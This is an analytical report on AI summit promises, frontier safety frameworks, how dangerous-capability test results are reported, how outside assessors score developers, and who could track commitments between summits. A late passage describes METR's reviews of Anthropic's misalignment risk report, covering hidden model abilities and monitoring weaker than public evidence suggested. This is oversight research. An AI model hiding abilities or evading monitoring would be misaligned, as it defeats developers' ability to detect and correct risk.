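| Risk thresholds | In 9 | General questions on assessing risk | Measurable levels, one not yet reached | How the developer sets and assesses them | All but Hiroshima |
| Test methods | Drawing out abilities in 7, timing in 9 | General questions on testing | How the developer ran and scored each test | Summary of risk assessments | Topic only |
| Test results | — | No figures required | All relevant results, with random samples | Summary | EU and California |
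| Safeguards | On release in 12, against theft in 11 | General questions on managing risk | Every safeguard and its limitations | How the developer applies them | All |
| Outside testing | Part of accountability | General questions on working with others | Evaluators' reports, or the reason for having none | How far outsiders took part | EU and California |
| Incidents | — | How the organisation manages them | Report within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | All but METR |
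| Changes since the last version | Rules for updating in 12 | New report each year | Log of what changed and why | New framework and reasons within 30 days | EU and California in detail |

The lists overlap most on safeguards and least on test results, partly because a framework describes future tests and can't contain their results. But the Hiroshima questionnaire covers what organisations already do, and it doesn't require any scores either. The European and Californian rules cover the same topics in every row, although the European rules require much more detail. A company that has written a European model report should therefore have most of what California requires, and a summit host could start from the shared topics instead of negotiating a new list.

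### How to read a dangerous-capability result

A report should contain more than test scores, because a score alone can mislead. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 things to report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) then applied the list to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

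OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models had probably got as far as they could on the easier format, which hid the difference between them. OpenAI named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so there is little reason to think OpenAI was concealing the difference.

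Readers also need to know which version of the model the developer tested. A version with safeguards may score low because it refuses dangerous questions, but a criminal who breaks the safeguards can use the model's full abilities. McCaslin and colleagues therefore prefer developers to test the model with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards doesn't always score higher, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less able.

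A model may score low just because the testers did not try very hard. They can give it better instructions, more tools or more attempts. In the safety institutes' first joint exercise, a more careful set-up raised the score by about nine points. None of the three reports fully described how much effort the testers made. The EU Code requires developers to put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model could.

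Reports should also give a baseline for each score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts took a harder version than the model did, which made the model look better.

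Readers can work out how much a score could be due to chance only if the report gives the number of questions. Anthropic's report included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. Suppose a model gets 20 of them right, a score p of about 61%. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the testers might have asked, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.61 × 0.39/33), or about 8.5 percentage points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the score, or 44% to 77%. If experts score 50%, we can't tell from this test whether the model is better than they are. With 330 questions and the same score, the range narrows to between 55% and 66%, and the model is probably better.

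Finally, the developer should say what the score means, preferably before running the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score would only mean that more testing was needed. A developer that waits until after the test to interpret the score can always find a reason to call its model safe. None of the three reports specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

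Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one of the reports, but individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in Google's report met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying each other. All three companies published their reports before the criteria existed, so they could not have followed them. The people who applied the criteria had also helped write them. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly.

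### Objections to standard contents

Some test details would help attackers or rivals if published. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a safety institute, which then confirms this in the report. In California, a developer that removes information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These rules deal fairly well with security, because readers at least know that something is missing. They work less well for trade secrets, because the developer decides what counts as one and the statute requires no routine check of its decisions. An institute also needs access to confirm what a developer left out, and Britain's has sometimes lost that access.

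Small companies may not have the staff for all this. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the revised questionnaire takes three to four hours, but Bogen and colleagues found that smaller firms could lack the people and policy knowledge to work out what to write. Lawmakers mostly accepted this objection. The EU Code lets small firms give less detail, and California reserves its stricter duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Limited staff is a good reason to ask less of a firm that builds on someone else's model, but a weak reason to ask less of a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

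The Hiroshima reports support the complaint that standard forms encourage box-ticking, but how easily a company can get away with an empty answer depends on the question. McCaslin and colleagues avoided asking whether a report describes how a test was developed, because almost any sentence would satisfy that question. They ask who wrote the test questions, what experience the writers had and whether anyone independently checked the answers. The random samples in the EU Code are even harder to fake, because the developer cannot choose only the harmless ones and a specialist can judge whether the model's answers would help someone. Unfortunately, the developer has to show them only to the AI Office.

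The number of questions, the model version and the baseline are worth reporting for almost any test, so a format can require them even while the science is still changing. Others worry about fixing a format this early, which would be a serious problem if it prescribed particular tests. McCaslin and colleagues call their list version 1 and limit it to sets of questions or tasks, leaving out experiments with human volunteers and attempts to break safeguards. The European Commission instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which keeps the rules current but leaves room to dispute which methods qualify. Keeping a short core the same while letting technical details change would make reports from different years comparable.

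### When reporting becomes law

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that declines to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with stricter requirements for large developers. New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act.

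California now requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish, which is the biggest change for the Seoul commitments. A company that ignores its own threshold now breaks the law as well as its promise. The law also settles when test results must be published, a question raised by the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under this law, Google could not have waited a month after deployment to publish the model's results.

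A company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage cautious wording, since a developer that promises less has less to comply with. The maximum penalty is only $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Legislators cut it from $10 million late in the process, according to California Assembly (2025).

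ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". A Californian developer could publish a report showing that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, unless its own framework forbids this. The EU Code is stricter, because developers that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves. But a stricter law might not have passed in California, where the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. If so, what companies agree to put in their voluntary documents may limit what legislators can require later.

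The voluntary promises still add to European law. The companies at Seoul promised transparency to the public, while in Europe the most useful documents go to a regulator. The companies also promised not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that promise applies even in countries that have no such law.

### Reporting on summit promises

These laws do not require anyone to report on a summit promise, and they place no reporting duties on the governments that made most of the promises about research. A government's progress report could be short. For the hospital test that Ruritania promised, it might read:

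> The promise was to publish, before the next summit, a test of whether frontier models can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The test is late because two testers left, and the new date is 1 October. So far, 30 of 40 tasks are finished, and a trial run by a second institute is planned. The project has $2 million, of which $1.5 million was in the budget before the summit.

This entry separates finished work from plans, which most of the Hiroshima reports failed to do. The budget line shows how much of the money was new. Giving the reason and the new date follows the EU Code's idea of recording failures with their causes.

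An official could write the entry in an afternoon, but getting a minister to approve the word "late" would probably take longer.

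## How do outside assessors score commitments, and how reliable are the scores?

Few people have time to read twelve safety frameworks and the model reports that go with them, so researchers and campaign groups read them and publish scores. A score depends on what the assessors ask, what evidence they accept and how they add up the answers. One team gave Anthropic 80% for keeping its promises to the White House, and another gave it 34% for its safety framework.

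### Turning a text into a score

An early attempt came just before the Bletchley summit, when the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers and leading companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, had 15 people compare six companies' policies with the practices. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for maybe meeting it and none for failing. Scores ranged from 48% of the maximum for Meta to 82% for Anthropic. All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the team took as a sign that its wording might be too broad.

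*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on promises they made themselves. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models, watermarking AI-generated images and protecting model files from theft. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model files, averaging 17% according to the team's summary.

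The non-profit SaferAI used a finer scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

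The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the same month. Seven outside reviewers read evidence on nine companies, organized under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

### Weights and the peer ceiling

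SaferAI's overall score is a weighted average. If sᵢ is a company's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1, the total is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

For example, SaferAI gave Amazon 90% for describing precisely how it protects its model files and 50% for proof that these measures were sufficient. The first score has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, so the result was 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. SaferAI then combined such results into scores on four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49% on the four, which average to 34%.

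SaferAI's weights reflect its own judgement of what matters. Wang and colleagues avoided choosing weights by counting all 30 indicators equally, but this still gives some commitments more weight than others. The commitment on public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If the eight commitments are counted equally instead, the average score falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft overtakes Google. The White House text does not establish which method is right.

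SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies the best practice found anywhere on each criterion. If sᵢⱼ is the score of company j on criterion i, the ceiling is

C = w₁ · maxⱼ s₁ⱼ + w₂ · maxⱼ s₂ⱼ + … + wₙ · maxⱼ sₙⱼ

If one company scores 80% on thresholds and 20% on audits, and another scores the reverse, each averages 50% with equal weights. A company that copied what each does better would average 80%. In SaferAI's results, the ceilings for the four dimensions were 47, 39, 54 and 75%, which average 54%. That is three times the median and well above Anthropic's 34%.

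The ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that a practice is impossible, because a competitor has already promised it in writing. It is weaker evidence that one company could do everything at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and SaferAI suggests that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling also uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so if the researchers scored one company a little too generously, the error is likely to raise the ceiling.

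### When one missing part matters most

Averages let a company make up for a missing promise with good marks elsewhere. Suppose two companies have each promised four equally important things, and the pass mark is 50%.

| Part of the promise | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | 100% | 60% |
| Describe safeguards | 100% | 60% |
| Let outsiders test its models | 100% | 60% |
| Stop if the safeguards fail | 0% | 60% |
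| Average | 75% | 60% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 60% |

If the assessors average the parts, both companies pass and A comes first. If they require a pass on every part, A fails and B passes, even though neither company has changed.

The companies at Seoul agreed to the whole text, so a scoring rule that requires every part is closer to what they signed. The Midas Project used such a rule when it counted ten of sixteen signatories as falling short. But that rule groups a company that forgot to explain one safeguard with a company that published nothing. Averaging is fairer when strength in one area compensates for weakness in another, as when outside auditors check a company whose own testing is thin, but precise thresholds do not compensate for having no plan to stop.

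A company's promise to halt development has little influence on its total SaferAI score. The criterion for it counts for 20% of a group that makes up 65% of one of four equally weighted dimensions, or about 3% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). Anthropic scored 50% on this criterion for its May 2025 framework, then removed its promise to pause unilaterally in a new version in February 2026. If SaferAI gave the new version zero on this criterion and changed no other score, Anthropic's total would fall from 34% to about 33%. Anyone following only the totals would hardly notice one of the most important changes a company has made to its framework.

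### "May" instead of "will"

SaferAI's researchers gave lower marks for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". They found the weaker wording in most of the companies' promises to pause. No company scored above 50% on this criterion. xAI was one of the four that reached 50%, and it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Other companies made their promises depend on what their rivals do. Meta's threshold applies if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a Meta model may not count if a competitor has already released one that can guide the same attack. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without similar ones had reached the same capability, though Anthropic said it would then publicly acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act. If several developers have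 clauses like these, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

SaferAI accepts that flexible wording is useful while companies are still learning how to manage these risks. Independent auditors could also hold a company to account without a firm public promise, and SaferAI gives credit for this on some criteria. But most frameworks contain few firm promises and little independent auditing. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to regular outside reviews.

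While SaferAI was working on the study, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks. Both had removed specific promises.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | It "may also provide" outside experts with unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
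| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |

xAI also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. The companies might have had good reasons, and a company can loosen a document without changing how its staff work. But Google and xAI had agreed at Seoul to explain publicly how their approaches changed, so a missing explanation is more direct evidence of whether they kept that promise than the change in their scores. Anthropic also weakened its framework by removing the promise to pause, but it published its reasons at length. SaferAI scores only what a framework contains, so a company would lose the same marks with or without an explanation.

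### Silence counted as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator if they found no adequate public evidence. But only one of the eight White House commitments was about publishing information. A company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly because it never wrote about them.

This matters most for the result on model files, because a company has good reason not to disclose its defences. The 17% average also contains an error. Wang and colleagues count Palantir among eleven companies with no points for protecting model files in their summary, but give it all three in their detailed results. Including those points raises the average to 23%.

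That 23% represents 11 yes answers to 48 yes-or-no questions, three for each of 16 companies. In the other 37 cases, the company may have broken its commitment, or met it without disclosing the evidence. If the companies' public claims are true, the real figure could be anywhere between 23% and 100%. Reporting "no evidence found" separately from "evidence of failure" would have been clearer. Still, some companies described their defences without obvious harm, so the others could probably reveal more.

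Companies can also score well without taking action. Watermarking got the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that don't generate images or audio passed automatically. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the American safety institute. But Wang and colleagues gave no automatic credit for sharing information about risks there, since they couldn't tell whether any company did.

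SaferAI's rule is stricter in one way, because it ignores even public evidence that is not in the company's framework. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended testing for unexpected dangers, but its framework had no commitment to do this, so SaferAI gave the framework zero for identifying unknown risks. SaferAI reasons that an old paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned.

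### A promise is not conduct

Conversely, a company can score well for a promise it hasn't kept. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitment to report risks publicly, although xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. The score is consistent with SaferAI's method, which takes frameworks at face value, but it means readers can't use SaferAI's scores to tell which companies kept their promises.

The Future of Life Institute also tries to cover conduct. Its reviewers see safety test results, reports of incidents, and evidence on whether outsiders tested a model before release. But the institute relies mainly on public information and assumes that companies' official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as how much a company spends to protect its model files, because companies rarely disclose them.

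The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators in one of the index's six domains. They would make up one sixtieth of a company's overall grade if reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, but reviewers can choose their own weights, so the actual share is unknown. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, so their low grades aren't evidence that they broke the commitments. Mistral did sign, and its lack of a framework is a better basis for criticism than its F grade.

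### Who chooses the questions

Unlike Wang and colleagues, who took their indicators from the promises, SaferAI took its criteria from other industries. It checked, for example, whether a company had an executive responsible for risk, a board committee and an internal audit team. These are sensible criteria for a company that might build something dangerous, but the companies at Seoul promised only to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. A company could therefore keep every promise and still get a low score. SaferAI calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark.

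SaferAI also helped G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses that it helped and publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism. G42 could also have ranked well without favouritism, because a framework written with advice from people who know the criteria is more likely to meet them.

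Some indicators in the AI Safety Index reflect concerns about advanced AI that the Future of Life Institute shares with several of its reviewers. For example, companies get credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. A company could reject that statement and still keep every promise it made at a summit. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and three of those four got an F. This may be because careless companies are less likely to answer surveys, because the reviewers had less evidence in these companies' favour, or both.

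Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download. The company said that its customers decide how to use these models and can add their own safety controls, and that outsiders can examine them. The complaint is partly fair, because a developer of open models can't monitor everyone who uses them and so will score badly on any indicator that depends on such monitoring.

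But developers' loss of control over open models is also a real risk. In 2023 guidance that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues quote to explain Meta's low score, the British government warned that developers of open models lack many of the usual ways to prevent misuse and cannot easily withdraw a model. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since Meta releases open models too and has published one. A fairer index might give open developers more credit for letting outsiders test their models, but it would still have to mark Mistral down for not having a framework.

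### Would another team give the same score?

Two members of Wang's team scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If each scorer had given a pass at random 53% of the time, about the final rate, they would have agreed on 0.53² + 0.47², or about 50%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa compares the actual agreement with this figure:

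κ = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, which is modest for yes-or-no questions about public documents. On average, they disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 indicators. OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator, so we can infer very little from their order. Apple scored 23 points below the next company, a gap that is much harder to explain by disagreement between scorers.

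The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. This may help them be frank, but outsiders can't tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or one harsh marker pulled a grade down. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C is weak evidence that its conduct got worse. Its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute had added a new reviewer and two indicators, on military use and serious incidents.

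The table compares how the assessors rated some of the same companies.

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2023 | Wang and colleagues, evidence to 2024 | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% | Not assessed |
| Meta | 48% | 67% | 21% | D+ |
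| Amazon | 58% | 67% | 18% | Not assessed |

The levels differ too much between columns to be usefully compared. Anthropic's score is less than half as high in SaferAI's ratings as in Wang's study, but its safety practices didn't decline by that much. The order is steadier, with Anthropic first or second every time, though it changes in places. Meta is just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments, while the other assessors also looked at research and model cards.

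The assessors are not fully independent of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for judging frameworks and drew on its evidence. It also uses a list of safety research by Stein-Perlman, one of the 2023 assessors. If these teams all overlook the same problem, comparing their rankings won't reveal it.

### What unpublished evidence can change

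A few outsiders see more than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. The report uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that Anthropic could probably limit the harm from kinds of misbehaviour it already knows about.

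*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the internal version of the report for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor who had only the public report would probably have scored the monitoring higher.

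The reason the risk is low could soon matter. If it is low because current models can't do enough damage, it may rise when the next model arrives, whereas good safeguards may keep it low.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November, after METR had received much more private data about how far Anthropic's models speed up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A scorecard would give Anthropic credit for having such a threshold, but the question that matters for a promise like the one at Seoul is whether a model has crossed it. Even reviewers with unusual access could not answer that definitively.

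Outside review may also change the document being reviewed. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published this original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Readers can't see the private evidence, so they have to take some of this on trust, including the terms on which METR got that evidence. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments, none of which affected their conclusions. But a veto is still a problem, because readers may never hear about a review that the company blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR was allowed to reveal whether Anthropic had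 redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

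Gyges wrote before the October and November reviews, in which METR criticised Anthropic's methods and questioned whether a threshold had held. Those reviews are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic tells it. The point about authority still applies, because Anthropic chose to let METR in, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

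## Who could keep track between summits?

Outside assessors have mostly scored companies, but governments made most of the promises about safety research. Between summits, nobody has the job of asking those governments what they have done. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the New Delhi declaration contains principles but no accountability mechanism.

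Suppose Ruritania promises at Geneva in June 2027 to publish its test of AI and hospital hacking by the end of that year. By January 2028 it still hasn't published the test. The Swiss officials who negotiated the promise have gone back to their old jobs, and the Emirati officials who took over are busy with their own summit. Someone needs to notice, write to the Ruritanian ministry, publish the reply and keep the file for whoever hosts in 2029. This requires staff who stay from one summit to the next, enough standing to get a reply, and a little money, but no legal power.

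### A small office for the summits

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a January 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contains the fullest plan for such a team. Thirty people wrote it, just before the Paris summit, including Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, two people from Google DeepMind, and several Chinese researchers. They didn't all agree with every recommendation.

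The memo's main proposal for continuity was a small core team that would stay in place across several summits, while each host added staff. The group considered leaving everything to the host but expected records and knowledge to get lost. It also considered a permanent, independent body, which would give the most continuity but cost more and require complex negotiations.

The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, using a multi-year agenda. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical staff would meet, partly to review progress on earlier promises. If they had met in the autumn of 2024, someone would have had to admit that the promised proposals on risk thresholds did not exist yet, when there were still a few months to write them.

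A July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* found that the summits still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. The table compares the original proposals with where things stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly. The 2028 host was public by February 2026, but there is no bidding or vote |
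| Past, present and next hosts plan together | Informally |
| Hold a summit every year | Roughly. The gap between New Delhi and Geneva is 16 months |
| Review progress at technical meetings between summits | No |
| Keep a small core team across several summits | No |
| Separate track for advanced AI | No |
| Shared agenda for several years | No |

Hosts have adopted the proposals that help them organise an event. They have not adopted those that would make someone responsible for old promises.

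Hosts do have informal contact with each other. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council (2026), said in January that it had prepared its bid in close collaboration with India. President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that Geneva was ready to host and that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates (Swissinfo, 2026). But hosts talk mostly about their own plans. In December, India and Switzerland were discussing data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing (Free Press Journal, *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*, 2026).

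One objection to a secretariat is that it would become too bureaucratic. The Oxford Martin group warned that rigid procedures could put off leaders who like to shape a summit around their own priorities. That is a good argument against an office that sets the agenda or picks the guests, but a much weaker one against an office that only keeps a list of promises. The main research promises from all four summits fit into a ten-row table, so two officials could probably keep it up to date alongside other work.

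Independence is a bigger problem. The office would work for the governments whose promises it was tracking, and some of them would pay its staff, who may be reluctant to say that those governments are late. The office could reduce this problem by publishing each government's full reply next to a link to whatever that government has produced, and letting others judge whether the promise was kept.

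Staff assigned to follow up still help, because leaders lose interest quickly. Brookings reports that the G7 launched its revised questionnaire for AI developers in May 2026, and that its leaders did not mention the scheme in any of their summit texts a month later. The scheme continues because the OECD has staff who run it.

### A smaller group for frontier AI

The Oxford Martin group also wanted to split the summits into two tracks. A core group of governments would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading developers present, possibly as observers. A much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public. The argument is that a few governments with relevant expertise can reach more agreement than a hundred governments can. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* noted that France had invited about 90 countries and said the effects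 were uncertain.

Fewer than a dozen members ran the safety institutes' joint tests, which supports the case for small groups. The summit record supports it less clearly, because the larger group at Seoul was the one that set dates.

Choosing the members would also be awkward. The Oxford Martin group suggested sixteen, including the United States, China, the EU, India and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and Switzerland were not on this provisional list, although Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes. Only core members could host summits under the proposal, so Geneva could not have held the next one if governments had adopted the proposal with that list.

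A small group may well be better at negotiating a promise about testing frontier models, but there is less reason to limit the follow-up to that group. Countries without a frontier developer are also affected by the results, and they have less to lose from an honest report.

### Partnership on AI's progress hub

A non-profit could start without waiting for governments to agree. On 6 July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced the Global AI Progress Hub, an online platform where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. Partnership on AI plans to start tracking actions from international summits, and to open the platform to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. It will also publish an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, assessing the evidence collected.

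Partnership on AI has advantages that a summit host lacks. It has existed since 2016, has more than 150 partner organisations and isn't replaced every year. But it can't make anyone answer. Contributors describe their own work, and organisations with good news are the most likely to take part. Neither of the early contributors it named builds frontier models. They were BBC StoryWorks, which makes sponsored content for the BBC, and a series on AI for medium-sized powers run by New America, an American think tank.

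Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, said the field has principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". The announcement doesn't explain who will verify the entries. It calls the annual report independent and says people from several sectors will guide its methods. That could mean anything from checking every claim to summarising what contributors sent in.

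Its independence is open to question too. Partners are helping to fund the project, and Partnership on AI's members include companies. Finlay co-led the session on safe AI at the UN's dialogue in July. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* also promised regular calls to gather recommendations for the Swiss hosts. These ties should give the organisation good contacts and early knowledge of what governments are planning, but they also mean it may end up assessing promises it helped to write.

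The hub's most important choice will be how to treat signatories that report nothing. If it publishes only what organisations send in, a government that ignored its promise won't appear at all. Listing every promise in the summit texts would leave that government with an empty row, which a journalist could ask about. This approach needs no cooperation from signatories, but it may be uncomfortable for an organisation that depends on its partners' goodwill.

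### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership of any candidate. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to carry out a commitment in the Global Digital Compact. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings, all 193 member states had a seat, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (La Télé, 2026), a news agency report, counted participants from more than 170 countries, so some member states probably did not attend.

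DFRLab wanted the dialogue to develop the measurable indicators that New Delhi had left out. The first session struck some participants at a Brookings forum later that month as too abstract for that, though others saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI.

The dialogue may also end too soon to help. Under its current mandate it will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Unless the General Assembly renews the mandate, the dialogue will finish before anyone has made a promise at Geneva. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year term and plans a short paper on how well different approaches to AI governance work. But its co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations for fear of politicising its evidence, and they would probably consider it at least as political to declare that a particular government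 had broken a commitment.

The UN has experience following up on old summits. It still holds an annual forum on the goals from its information society summits of 2003 and 2005, and in 2026 the forum was working on revised indicators and a new two-year reporting cycle. But two years is a long time in AI. A government that promised in 2024 to test "the next generation of models" could have failed to test several generations before its first report was due.

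Governments may also care more about following up other subjects. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received before the July session, governments were the only group that put help with building AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. A record run by the UN's members might therefore contain a lot about training courses and computing centres but little about dangerous capabilities.

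The UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety, separate from the AI summit series, in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments to go further and develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

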